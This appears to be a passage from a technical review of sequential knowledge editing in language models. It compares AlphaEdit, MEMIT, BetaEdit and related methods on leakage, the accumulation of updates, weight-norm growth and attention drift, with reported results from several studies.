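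Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the quality of the generated text. Fluency was 8 to 15 per cent below the published figures, and consistency, which compares generated text with reference text about the new fact, was lower by a factor of roughly 3 to 10. They suspected a fault in the official code's text generator. Replacing the generator brought the unedited models' consistency closer to the published values, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. They could not determine whether the remaining problem came from the code or from the edits.

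Scores also fell when Suresh and Hariharan went beyond the 3,000 edits that Fang and colleagues had tested. After 5,000 edits, success was between 48 and 49 per cent in all three models, about chance level. After 10,000, it had risen to 97.8 per cent in GPT-J and 69.4 per cent in Llama 3, but was still 48.5 per cent in GPT-2 XL. Suresh and Hariharan do not know whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. Llama 3 recovered partially on CounterFact but not as a whole, since its F1 score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

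AlphaEdit also did badly on two newer models. In Gemma 2 2B, its success rate was only 45.3 per cent, perhaps because that model rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. Phi-3 scored 48.9 per cent after editing, but it had scored 46.4 per cent before any edit, when the new objects should have been much less probable than the true ones. The prompts or scoring were probably faulty for that model, so the result is weak evidence about projection.

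Suresh and Hariharan compared the models before and after AlphaEdit edits, but they did not compare AlphaEdit with and without its projector. Their study therefore supports AlphaEdit's scores but does not show what produced them.

### The change on the preserved keys

Liu and colleagues tested the guarantee directly by measuring ‖ΔK₀‖, which they call knowledge leakage, where Δ is the sum of all updates so far. This is the square root of the total squared change that ROME minimises, and projecting onto an exact null space would keep it at zero.

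Over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage was above zero and kept growing, with or without the history term. It was often larger than MEMIT's, which is less surprising given that MEMIT still penalises leakage and AlphaEdit does not.

Methods that leaked more than MEMIT did not always produce a worse model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding the history term to AlphaEdit largely preserved both the edits and the MMLU score over 2,000 edits, even though the method still leaked. Some leakage therefore seems tolerable. Its effect probably depends on its direction and on how later layers respond to it, which the measure doesn't capture.

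At larger scales, the ranking of the editors depended on the model. In these runs, both editors used the history term and made one edit at a time, and an edit counted as successful only if the new object was the model's top prediction:

| Model | MEMIT, 5,000 edits | AlphaEdit, 5,000 edits | MEMIT, 10,000 edits | AlphaEdit, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
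| Qwen3 4B | 85.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-J | 74.5% | 95.9% | 27.2% | 82.6% |

The Llama 3 result after 5,000 edits agrees with the reproduction, since a collapsed model scores zero on this measure and about 50 per cent on the other. The GPT-J results conflict. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit still worked well after 5,000 edits, while Suresh and Hariharan found that it performed at chance level after the same number. Batch size may partly explain the difference, since one team made edits one at a time and the other made them in batches of 100.

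MEMIT's 87.1 per cent on Llama 3 also raises doubts about the original comparison, in which MEMIT reached only 65.7 per cent after 2,000 edits on an easier measure. Fang and colleagues give a formula for MEMIT that includes the history term, but MEMIT's own code lacks it. If their baseline also lacked it, part of AlphaEdit's advantage came from accounting for earlier edits rather than from projection.

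### Switching the projector off

AlphaEdit differs from MEMIT in several ways, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of projection. Fang and colleagues nevertheless credit the projection alone with an average improvement of 36.7 per cent across most existing editors. Yang and colleagues tested this claim by changing one part of AlphaEdit at a time. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and 975 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, and kept the history term throughout.

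They first inspected the default projector, P. Only a few dozen directions exceeded the threshold, and P was almost identical to the identity matrix, which would leave every key unchanged. This alone is weak evidence that P barely affects the keys, because keys at this layer have 14,336 dimensions, and the diagonal entries of a projector that removes 50 directions would still average 0.997. Those 50 are the directions in which the preserved keys are largest, so removing them could take away much of a typical key.

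The better evidence comes from switching the projector off while keeping λ fixed. This hardly changed edit success, success on rephrased prompts or specificity over most of the range of λ. Without the projector, AlphaEdit's formula contains no information about the preserved keys. It becomes a least-squares fit with a penalty on the size of the update, plus the history term.

Another pair of results in the same work suggests that the projector does help specificity a little. Yang and colleagues ran a version of their own editor with a uniform penalty on all weights, which is mathematically the same as AlphaEdit without its projector. With λ at 0.001, that version had a specificity of 72.2 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for AlphaEdit at the same λ. Success was 99.9 per cent in both. If the two runs shared all their other settings, the projector raised specificity by nearly 3 points.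 In a separate test at λ = 1, AlphaEdit's specificity varied by only about 0.3 points between random seeds, so the gap is probably more than noise.

For AlphaEdit without the projector, Yang and colleagues also report only the three CounterFact scores, not perplexity or general benchmarks. Any benefit from protecting the directions the projector discards might show up in those other measures, because ordinary text uses these directions most.

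### Regularisation and stricter thresholds

Varying λ from 0.00001 to 10 with the projector unchanged strongly affected all three scores. The editor collapsed at the weakest settings. Yang and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's behaviour depends mainly on regularisation, the penalty on the size of the update.

Most of that effect lies at the very weak end. At λ = 0.00001, the size of each batch's update grew by many orders of magnitude during the run. At 0.0001 it had large spikes, and from 0.001 upwards it stayed bounded. Between 0.001 and 1, the scores barely moved:

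| Model | λ | Success | Rephrased prompts | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 99.8% | 90.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.001 | 99.9% | 90.8% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 100.0% | 64.2% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.001 | 99.3% | 65.4% | 62.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1 | 99.5% | 75.8% | 72.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.001 | 99.6% | 76.6% | 73.1% |

In Llama 3 and Olmo 3, specificity was slightly higher with the weaker penalty. AlphaEdit therefore needs enough regularisation to stay stable, but strengthening the penalty further does not reliably protect more facts.

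Very similar keys could be one cause of the instability. Suppose a batch contains the keys (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), and the edits should change their values by δ and −δ. An update that satisfies both exactly must rely on the small difference between the keys, and it moves the value of a bystander with key (0, 1) by 200δ. With regularization λ = 0.00001, the bystander still moves by 167δ. With λ = 1, it moves by only 0.01δ, but the update makes almost none of either edit. A projector that keeps both directions does not prevent this instability.

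Yang and colleagues also made the projection stricter by lowering the threshold, which removed more directions. Specificity rose, but edit success and performance on rephrased prompts dropped sharply. They say this is because the removed directions also carry information that the edit needs.

Forbidding more of the change along preserved keys protected more facts. This is consistent with the covariance explanation, but specificity might have risen simply because the edits were weaker, since a failed edit also does little damage. The edited key receives the share ‖Pk‖²/(λ + ‖Pk‖²) of δ, which shrinks as the projector removes more of the key. If ‖Pk‖² falls from 9 to 1 with λ = 1, the share drops from 90 to 50 per cent. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to rescale each update so that the edited key received the same share of δ at every threshold.

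### Whether the two studies agree

Both studies used Llama 3 8B and CounterFact, and edited layers 4 to 8, but they differ in most other respects:

| | Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | 2,000 for leakage, up to 10,000 for scores | 975 |
| Batch size in the main experiments | 1 | 100 |
| λ taken as AlphaEdit's default | 10 | 1 |
| Change on preserved keys | measured | not measured |
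| Change to the projector | protects earlier edits too, with regular updates | switched off, or made stricter |

Yang and colleagues agree with Liu and colleagues that AlphaEdit's projection does not work as the theory describes. If the default projector removes only a few dozen directions, edits can still use nearly all the others. The preserved keys have small components in most of those directions, so we should then expect leakage. Yang and colleagues' account of the projector therefore helps explain what Liu and colleagues measured.

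The proposed remedies seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues abandon projection, while Liu and colleagues keep it in their editor, BetaEdit. BetaEdit restores the penalty on the preserved keys and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits so that it also covers facts edited earlier. Without the expanded projector, BetaEdit's success on CounterFact fell to zero after 5,000 edits in both Llama 3 and Qwen3.

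But they tested different projectors. Yang and colleagues found a projector computed from Wikipedia text before any edits nearly useless, while BetaEdit needs one that also blocks directions used by earlier edits. The benefit of BetaEdit's projector appeared only at several times the number of edits that Yang and colleagues made. Lyu and colleagues' measurements also show that AlphaEdit's fixed Wikipedia projector leaves a good part of the edited facts' keys unprotected. They found that ‖PKₚ‖, the overall size of what remains of those keys after projection, grows steadily with the number of edits, though some of that growth is automatic because each edit adds a key.

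### What remains of the covariance explanation

Yang and colleagues' results refute the idea that AlphaEdit succeeds by confining edits to a space that the preserved keys do not use, at least for about a thousand edits to Llama 3. The measured leakage shows that the edits were not confined to that space, and removing the projector lowered specificity by at most a few points.

The covariance explanation predicts that damage will stop if the values of the preserved keys stay constant. In AlphaEdit those values changed, so the collapse after several thousand edits is not evidence against the explanation.

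BetaEdit provides some evidence in its favour, because Liu and colleagues tested it with and without the penalty on changes to the preserved keys. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, they report these results:

| Model | Success without penalty | Success with penalty | MMLU without penalty | MMLU with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 89.0% | 10.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 90.3% | 10.0 | 60.9 |
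| GPT-J | 95.9% | 96.6% | 24.2 | 25.0 |

Llama 3 and Qwen3 broke without the penalty and worked when it was restored. This comes close to removing the supposed cause while keeping the edit. GPT-J worked almost as well without the penalty, so any leakage was not enough to break it.

The penalty reduces leakage, but it also makes the updates smaller, and Yang and colleagues' experiments show that too little regularisation is enough to cause collapse. In BetaEdit's printed formulas, a heavier penalty also narrows the space in which the projector permits edits. The recovery could come from any of these three changes.

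Yang and colleagues' own editor, FisherEdit, can protect unrelated knowledge without using the preserved keys. It penalises changes to each weight according to how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight, as estimated from 1,000 MMLU questions. Over three random seeds on Llama 3, its specificity was 73.9 per cent, against 73.8 per cent for AlphaEdit. This result doesn't show that leakage is harmless, because FisherEdit may reduce the harmful part of the leakage without measuring any keys.

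A control could tell these possibilities apart. The experimenter would randomly rotate C before using it in the penalty, which keeps its eigenvalues but assigns them to the wrong directions. They would then adjust the penalty's weight until the edits succeed as often as before and the updates have the same overall size. If leakage along the preserved keys causes the damage, the model should deteriorate much sooner with the rotated penalty. If the model lasts just as long, the size of the updates matters more than their direction.

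## Directions shared by many facts, and how updates add up

A series of edits changes the layer by the sum of the updates. The size of that sum depends on how large each update is and how closely the updates align in direction. Two editing methods that make equally large individual edits can therefore change the weights by very different amounts over many edits.

### Sharing on the input side and on the output side

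A rank-one update has the form Δ = δuᵀ, where the vector u determines how much of the residual δ is added to the output for each key. In ROME, u is C⁻¹k divided by the leverage. Two edits share input directions if their u vectors are similar, usually because their subjects have similar keys. They share output directions if their residuals are similar, perhaps because both edits change the answer to "Rome".

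To get the inner product of two updates, multiply their matching entries and add up the results. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, show that it splits into an output part and an input part:

⟨Δᵢ, Δⱼ⟩ = (δᵢ · δⱼ)(uᵢ · uⱼ)

If either part is zero, the updates are orthogonal. If both updates have size 1, with a cosine of 0.5 between the residuals and 0.2 between the input vectors, the inner product is 0.1. For n updates of size 1 in which every pair has the inner product ρ, the sum has size √(n + n(n − 1)ρ):

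| Inner product of each pair | Sum of 1,000 updates | Sum of 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 105 | 1,005 |
| 0.1 | 318 | 3,164 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Even an inner product of 0.01 between each pair more than triples the length of the sum of 1,000 updates. But if half the pairs have an inner product of 0.1 and half have −0.1, the cross terms cancel and the length is back at 32.

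Orthogonal updates can still damage each other's facts. Suppose two edits have the same key, (1, 0), and the residuals (1, 0) and (0, 1). The inner product of the two updates is zero, but each edit adds its whole residual to the other's value because their interference coefficient is 1. Input-side sharing determines whether edits shift an unedited fact's value at all, and whether the shifts from many edits reinforce one another depends on output-side sharing.

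The size of the sum is also not the same as how much it disturbs the preserved keys. When we compute the total squared change in their values, the input part for each pair is uᵢᵀCuⱼ instead of uᵢ · uⱼ, which gives more weight to directions where the preserved keys have large components. A large sum may do little harm if it lies mostly in directions where hardly any key has a significant component.

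### Measurements on the input side

Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *AnyEdit++*, study edits to long texts, which their method splits into segments with one key each. They prove that the error that other segments cause in segment j's value is at most:

Σ ‖δₜ‖ × |kₜᵀAkⱼ|, summed over the other segments t

Here A is the inverse of the key covariance. The error reaches this limit only if all the contributions point the same way, which requires shared directions on the output side as well. Tian and colleagues cut the text at surprising words instead of at fixed intervals. This lowered the average cosine between the segments' text embeddings from 0.594 to 0.509 and also made the keys in Llama 3.1 8B less similar. But these segments come from a single text, so the results may not carry over to separate facts.

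*MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares whole domains, such as factual knowledge and sentiment classification. Its Conflict Index is the fraction of permitted update directions that an editor loses when it must protect two domains instead of one. If protecting one domain leaves 600 permitted directions, protecting another leaves 400, and protecting both leaves 100, the index is 1 − 100/400 = 0.75.

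This index is zero if the two domains use exactly the same input directions, because protecting one domain then also protects the other. Editing is therefore easier when preserved facts share directions. An edit does harm when the edited key also lies in those shared directions, and the index does not measure this overlap.

No published study seems to have identified which MLP directions individual entities share. The coefficients Hu and colleagues measured come closest, but they describe pairs of keys, not directions that many facts share.

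### Making residuals overlap less

Chen and colleagues intervened on the output side. An editor normally searches for each target value separately, so it cannot directly penalise overlap with residuals it has not computed yet. They instead added a Lasso (L1) penalty on the sum of the absolute entries of δ, which pushes small entries towards zero. They reasoned that if each residual uses fewer coordinates, two residuals should share fewer.

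The penalty doesn't reduce overlap for every pair of residuals. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, and removing their small entries makes them identical. The penalty reduces overlap only if different edits tend to keep different coordinates.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the average absolute inner product over 500,000 pairs of residuals fell from 541 to 251. The targets still produced the new answers almost as well, with the average prediction loss rising only from 0.0152 to 0.0161. Chen and colleagues then made 2,000 edits in one batch with MEMIT, with and without the penalty:

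| Model and dataset | Penalty | Edits that succeeded | KL divergence, unrelated prompts | Same top prediction, unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | no | 92.3% | 2.23 | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | yes | 99.9% | 0.65 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | no | 79.5% | 3.97 | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | yes | 88.9% | 1.57 | 63.8% |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | no | 75.0% | 0.85 | 62.9% |
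| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | yes | 87.6% | 0.76 | 67.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | no | 61.2% | 0.81 | 65.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | yes | 84.6% | 0.61 | 71.6% |

Unrelated predictions changed less in all four comparisons, and more edits succeeded, so weaker edits cannot explain the improvement. The penalty also helped AlphaEdit. In GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, the share of unrelated prompts whose top prediction was unchanged rose from 60.5 to 75.4 per cent. The covariance settings and edited layers stayed the same, so these results are good evidence that the choice of residual causes a large part of the damage.

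These results are weaker evidence that overlap between residuals is the reason. An inner product depends on length as well as angle, and shortening every residual by 32 per cent would produce the same drop from 541 to 251 without changing any angle. Chen and colleagues argue against this explanation by showing that the largest entries kept their size while the small ones shrank. They also say that strengthening MEMIT's existing penalty on the residual's length hurts performance. But many small entries can together add substantially to a residual's length, and a shorter residual does less damage to every unrelated fact even if no two residuals overlap.

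Because the measurement uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether the original residuals reinforced or cancelled one another. Signed cosines, and a run with the sparse residuals rescaled to their original length, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

### Separating an edit from the subject's other facts

Facts about the same subject have nearly the same key, so no choice of covariance can protect one of them from an edit to another. An editor can still change the value it writes at that key, as DiKE does (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*).

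Before any editing, Zhang and colleagues' method, DiKE, trains a small network to split the subject's hidden state into two vectors, one related to the relation being edited and one unrelated. If the edit concerns the president of the United States, the model should be able to name the president from the related vector and the capital from the unrelated one. Another part of the network learns to rebuild the original state from both. To make an edit, DiKE searches for a change to the related vector only and penalises changes to the unrelated one.

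The resulting update multiplies MEMIT's update from the left:

Δ = (W₃ᵀW₃ + I)⁻¹ Δ(MEMIT)

W₃ is the trained matrix that extracts the unrelated vector from the subject's state. Multiplying from the left changes only the output side. If W₃ weights the first output coordinate by 3 and the second by 0, the edit's first coordinate shrinks to a tenth and its second stays the same. The interference coefficients do not change, so the subject's other facts receive the same share of the edit's output vector as before, but that vector is now less harmful.

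W₃ is the same for every edit, so the formula protects the same output directions whether the edit concerns the president or the capital. Only the search for the target can adapt the edit to the particular relation.

In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and AlphaEdit. For each edit, they checked one other fact about the same subject and one fact with a different subject, relation and object. The same-subject facts were much more vulnerable. They then built a benchmark, FINE-KED, which sorts same-subject facts into three levels by how similar their relation is to the edited one. They report that DiKE preserves these facts much better than other editors in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3, with comparable success on the edits.

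This fits the results of Takahashi and colleagues, in which facts with identical keys were affected differently, depending partly on their relations. Both results suggest that the output side determines which of a subject's facts survive. But DiKE changes both the search for the target and the update formula, so its overall advantage could come from either.

### Accounting for earlier edits

AlphaEdit's history term protects earlier edits by design, but it also helps to preserve general abilities, which is harder to explain. In the BetaEdit paper, Liu and colleagues offer an explanation. They compare MEMIT with a version that adds the earlier keys to the matrix it inverts:

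Δₜ = δₜkₜᵀ(λC + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ)⁻¹

By their theorem, including the earlier keys makes the sum of the updates smaller. A new update then avoids the input directions that earlier edits used, so it overlaps less with their updates.

Suppose λC is the identity matrix and two edits have the same key, (1, 0), and the same residual, of length 1. Without history, each update has size 1/2 and the sum is 1. With history, the second update shrinks to 1/3 and the sum is 0.83.

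The theorem assumes that no two updates have a negative inner product. If the second residual in this example points the opposite way, the updates cancel completely without history but sum to 0.17 with history, so the earlier keys make the total change larger. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases because opposing edits could restore the model, which would not match the steady growth in leakage they measured.

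The theorem's assumption is much stronger than steady growth requires, since the inner products need only be positive on average. The assumption holds for every pair only if the residuals' overlap and the input vectors' overlap never have opposite signs. The coefficients that Hu and colleagues measured were centred on zero, so many real pairs probably violate it. The theorem may still describe the typical case, but it does not guarantee the result for an actual series of edits.

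Adding any keys to the inverted matrix makes updates smaller, so Liu and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the keys come from past edits. Across 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, they tried replacing the past keys with keys from randomly chosen edits, doubling MEMIT's λ to 30,000, and setting the small entries of each update to zero. All three reduced the total change somewhat but made the edits notably less successful. The benefit of using past keys therefore doesn't come only from shrinking the updates, at least for edit success.

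### Linear, logarithmic and bounded growth

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, extend this analysis to a third kind of editor. Their batch-equivalent method corrects the earlier updates at every step, so that the weights equal what one large batch of all the edits so far would have produced. They prove an upper limit on the size of the edited matrix for each kind of editor. The limit grows linearly with the number of edits if the editor ignores history, grows logarithmically if it adds the past keys, and stays constant for the batch-equivalent editor.

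The example with identical keys reproduces all three rates. After 1,000 edits, each with a residual of length 1 in the same direction, the updates add up to 500 without history, about 6.5 with history, and just under 1 in the batch-equivalent case.

Part of that gap comes from how the editors measure the residual. Ordinary sequential editors measure it from the current weights, so a thousand residuals of length 1 move the target value further and further. The batch-equivalent guarantee requires fixed residuals, which an editor can get by measuring them from the original weights. All 1,000 edits in the example then have the same target value. The guarantee is exact only for a single layer, or for several layers that the editor treats independently.

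In the experiments, made one edit at a time, the three kinds of editor ranked as the theory predicts. With the history version of MEMIT, the weights grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits, just as edit success and accuracy on a sentiment test fell sharply. The batch-equivalent version kept working. These are its results on Qwen3-8B with CounterFact:

| | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
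| Successful edits | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Unrelated facts | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Weight norm, layer 4 | 170 | 212 |
| Weight norm, layers 5 to 8 | 177 to 191 | 189 to 214 |

Scores on unrelated facts (specificity) are low throughout, probably because the measure is strict. In the BetaEdit paper, even the unedited Qwen3-4B scored only 14 to 15 per cent. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, Qwen3-8B's specificity fell by about a fifth, but its MMLU score fell by only 3 per cent. Interference can therefore continue in a model whose weights and general abilities are nearly stable.

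*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) measured the overlap between updates directly, using the cosine between each update and the one before it, with and without a normalisation step based on running statistics of the edits. Stable editing coincided with cosines close to zero and updates of limited size. In a long series, though, even small cosines matter, because they have to stay well below 1/n for the sum of n updates to grow as if the updates were orthogonal. The cosine between successive updates is also weak evidence about the overlap between edits made hundreds of steps apart.

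### What happens to the edited weights

In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured the L1 norm of the edited matrix, which reflects the absolute size of its entries. During sequential zsRE edits to GPT-2 XL, the norm rose by 317 per cent with ROME and 61 per cent with MEMIT, while ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27 per cent. They conclude that each edit adds noise, which builds up and pulls the model away from its original behaviour.

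Xu and colleagues also plotted the layer's values for 200 prompts from another task. The edited model's values formed a separate cluster from the original ones, and moved back towards them as they set more columns of the update to zero. Removing any large part of an update would be expected to do the same, so this does not show that size causes the harm. Their editor, like that of Chen and colleagues, limits the changes in each new value to a few important coordinates. It preserved over 70 per cent of general abilities in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B.

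A nearly constant norm does not guarantee that a model's facts are safe, so the comparison with fine-tuning is less reassuring than it looks. In Meng and colleagues' tests, which used a different set-up, plain fine-tuning roughly halved GPT-2 XL's score on neighbouring subjects. Rotating all of a layer's outputs at random would change every value but leave the usual (Frobenius) norm the same.

A substantial change to a matrix can also raise its norm only slightly. If the updates add up to a change of norm 32 at right angles to a matrix of norm 170, the matrix's norm rises only to 173. If they add up to 318, it rises to 361.

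Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, propose that growth in the edited matrices could do harm by giving the edited layers a larger share of what is added to the residual stream. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the norm of the edited matrices had grown more than tenfold with MEMIT and had doubled with AlphaEdit, while the other layers' matrices stayed the same. Larger matrices produce longer output vectors. Before editing, the MLP in layer 8 accounted for about 1 per cent of the summed length of all the vectors that the layers add to the residual stream. After editing, it accounted for 7 per cent with AlphaEdit and almost 40 per cent with MEMIT. The five layers edited with MEMIT together accounted for 85 per cent.

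Later layers rescale the residual stream before using it, so one oversized contribution shrinks the others. If two orthogonal contributions both have length 1, rescaling their sum to length 1 reduces each to 0.71. If one grows to length 10, the other is reduced to 0.10. Information from the unedited layers is still present, but it is much weaker in the input to later layers. This could impair recall of any fact, however little its key overlaps with the edited ones.

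A related explanation is that edits can raise a matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. Singular values measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. When the ratio is high, a small relative change in the key can cause a large relative change in the value. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found that a sharp rise in the condition number often accompanied a rapid loss of general abilities in LLaMA-2-7B. Its method, PRUNE, counters this by reducing the large singular values of the accumulated update.

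PRUNE lowers the condition number but also makes the update smaller, so we can't tell from its benefits which of the two matters. The benefits are also short-lived. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues added PRUNE and three similar remedies to AlphaEdit without its history term, and the model lasted only a few hundred edits longer.

### Does growth cause the damage?

Growth and damage appear together in all these studies, but a failing editor could produce both. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, show how this could happen. For a ROME edit with C equal to the identity matrix, the squared norm of the weights changes by:

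(‖new value‖² − ‖old value‖²) / ‖k‖²

The weights grow only if the new value is longer than the one it replaces. In the experiments it usually was, and the search produced longer values as the weights grew. These longer values enlarged the weights further, which gives roughly exponential growth. The weights can therefore exceed the linear and logarithmic limits, which assume that the residuals stay below a fixed length.

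To break the loop, they rescaled each new value to a length measured in the unedited model. Gupta and colleagues instead penalised the size of the weight change. These are the CounterFact results, after 10,000 edits for the penalty and 20,877 for the rescaling:

| Model | Editor | Edit success | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT with penalty | 85.7% | 58.5% |
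| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 81.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT with penalty | 90.9% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 51.0% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Rescaled values | 98.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rescaled values | 90.4% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-J | Rescaled values | 98.7% | 60.8% |

Limiting weight growth produced a working model where MEMIT had collapsed to chance level. This is good evidence that growth causes the collapse, and it agrees with FisherEdit's finding that too weak a penalty on the update is enough to cause collapse. But rescaling also shortens some residuals, so smaller weights may not explain the whole effect.

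Limiting growth helped much less with neighbouring facts. With rescaled values, scores on these facts were still 13 points below the unedited model's in Qwen2.5, 23 in GPT-J and 29 in Llama 3. In Llama 2, where MEMIT had not collapsed, the penalty improved general benchmarks but slightly lowered the score on neighbouring subjects.

The penalty does not help every editor either. Gupta and colleagues added it to EMMET, the batch version of ROME, when editing Llama 2. Scores on general benchmarks did not improve appreciably, and the score on neighbouring subjects fell from 58.1 to 54.4 per cent at the setting that worked best for the edits. EMMET must reach each target exactly, so the penalty cannot reduce the residual it writes, only change how it spreads the update over input directions. That may push more of the change onto other facts' keys, though Gupta and colleagues leave the reason open.

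Changing the target worked better with EMMET. The usual search for a target continues until the model assigns far too high a probability to the new fact, averaging 0.99 in Llama 3 compared with 0.49 for facts learned in training. Stopping the search as soon as the new answer became the most probable one improved EMMET's results after 10,000 edits to Llama 3. Its score on neighbouring subjects rose from 49.1 to 55.7 per cent, and its edit success rose from 85.0 to 93.0 per cent.

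Growth also cannot explain the interference at the start of a series of edits. In GPT-J, a single ROME edit already lowers the score on neighbouring subjects by about 4 points, before any growth has built up.

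## Changes to attention and computation in later layers

The interference coefficient gives the exact change in a bystander's value at the edited matrix, but the model's answer depends on how every later layer responds to that change. These responses could explain why updates of similar size had such different effects on facts in Takahashi and colleagues' experiments.

### From the edited layer to the answer

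Suppose an edit to a fact about the Louvre adds pδ to the layer's output at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". This change passes through normalisation, attention and later MLPs before it can affect the answer, and it may shrink or grow on the way.

The model normalises (rescales) the token's hidden state before each layer uses it, which removes any change that only lengthens or shortens the state. Any other change shrinks relative to the state as later layers add to the state and lengthen it. For example, a change of length 1 is a tenth of a state of length 10, but a fiftieth of a state of length 50. This damping follows from the arithmetic, but nobody seems to have measured it in edited models.

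Attention can amplify a change. Each attention head gives every token so far a score, computed from that token's state and the state at the end of the prompt. An exponential function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head copies information from each token in proportion to its weight. If the Louvre's token has a weight of 0.10 and the edit raises its score by 2, its weight rises to 0.45, and the combined weight of the other tokens falls from 0.90 to 0.55. The edit therefore changes both what the head copies from the Louvre's token and how much the rest of the prompt contributes.

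This amplification is much weaker for a bystander with a small coefficient. With p = 0.1, the Eiffel Tower's score would rise by about 0.2, which would increase its attention weight from 0.10 to 0.12. Its value would move a tenth as far as the Louvre's, but its attention weight would move only about a twentieth as far.

Later MLPs can also damp or amplify the change, because they contain a nonlinear function. A ReLU neuron with an input of −0.5 outputs zero. If the edit adds 0.3, the output is still zero, but if it adds 3, the output is 2.5. Most language models use smoother functions, which weaken small changes of this kind without removing them.

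Tian and colleagues measured how strongly the loss at the last token of a text depends on the hidden state at each layer and position in Llama 3.1 8B. The sensitivity stayed nearly constant along the last token's residual stream but was much lower at distant tokens, whose influence has to pass through attention. A small change at a subject's name several words back should therefore have a weaker effect than the same change at the end of the prompt. The measurement uses gradients, which describe only small changes, so we can infer little from it about an edit large enough to change which tokens the model attends to.

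Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a different kind of amplification in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They divide the change in each direction of the hidden state by the usual variation in that direction. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a single edit often produced ratios above 1 in many directions. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the largest ratios at layer 30 were in the directions with the least variation. Layer 30 is far above the layers that MEMIT normally edits. Ren and colleagues argue that such distortions spread through later layers and damage unrelated knowledge.

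An edit can change the state along a direction by many times that direction's normal variation and still have little effect on the answer. If a direction normally varies by 0.001 and an edit changes it by 0.01, the ratio is 10, but the change is only a thousandth of the length of a state of length 10. Normalisation divides the whole state by a single number, so the change stays relatively small unless a later weight matrix magnifies that direction. The theory does not assume that directions with high ratios carry important information.

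### Attention drift

Attention can amplify an edit most when the prompt contains the edited subject, as when mentioning the Louvre made a model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Wang, Tang and colleagues studied such prompts in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025), after single edits made mainly with ROME on GPT-J. Some prompts stated the edited fact and then asked about a different subject. Others asked for an unrelated property of the edited subject, such as the Eiffel Tower's colour. On these, the edited model gave the newly inserted object an average probability of 48.4 per cent and the correct answer 3.3 per cent.

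To locate the error, Wang and colleagues ran the edited model on prompts that began with the edited fact, then copied its MLP or attention outputs into the unedited model, six layers at a time. Copying MLP outputs from around the edited layer lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 4.59 percentage points, and copying attention outputs from the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 3.74 points. The full edit lowered it by 5.26 points, less than the sum of the two, so the effects overlap, presumably because the attention outputs carry much of what the edited MLP added.

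An edit can change an attention head's output without changing its attention weights, because it changes the content the head copies. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the attention weights before and after the edit, and called the change "attention drift". Drift correlated with the probability of the wrong answer, at 0.49 when the prompt stated the edit first and 0.62 when it asked for another property of the edited subject. The distance the hidden state moved correlated much more weakly, at 0.01 and 0.31. When the prompt stated the edit first, the best predictor was the largest change in any single head's attention to the edited subject's last token.

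They then replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those from the unedited model. This reduced the probability of the wrong answer by 54 or 90 per cent, depending on the type of prompt, which is causal evidence that attention drift contributes to the damage. But the test covered only facts that should have stayed the same, so it does not show whether the edit itself survived.

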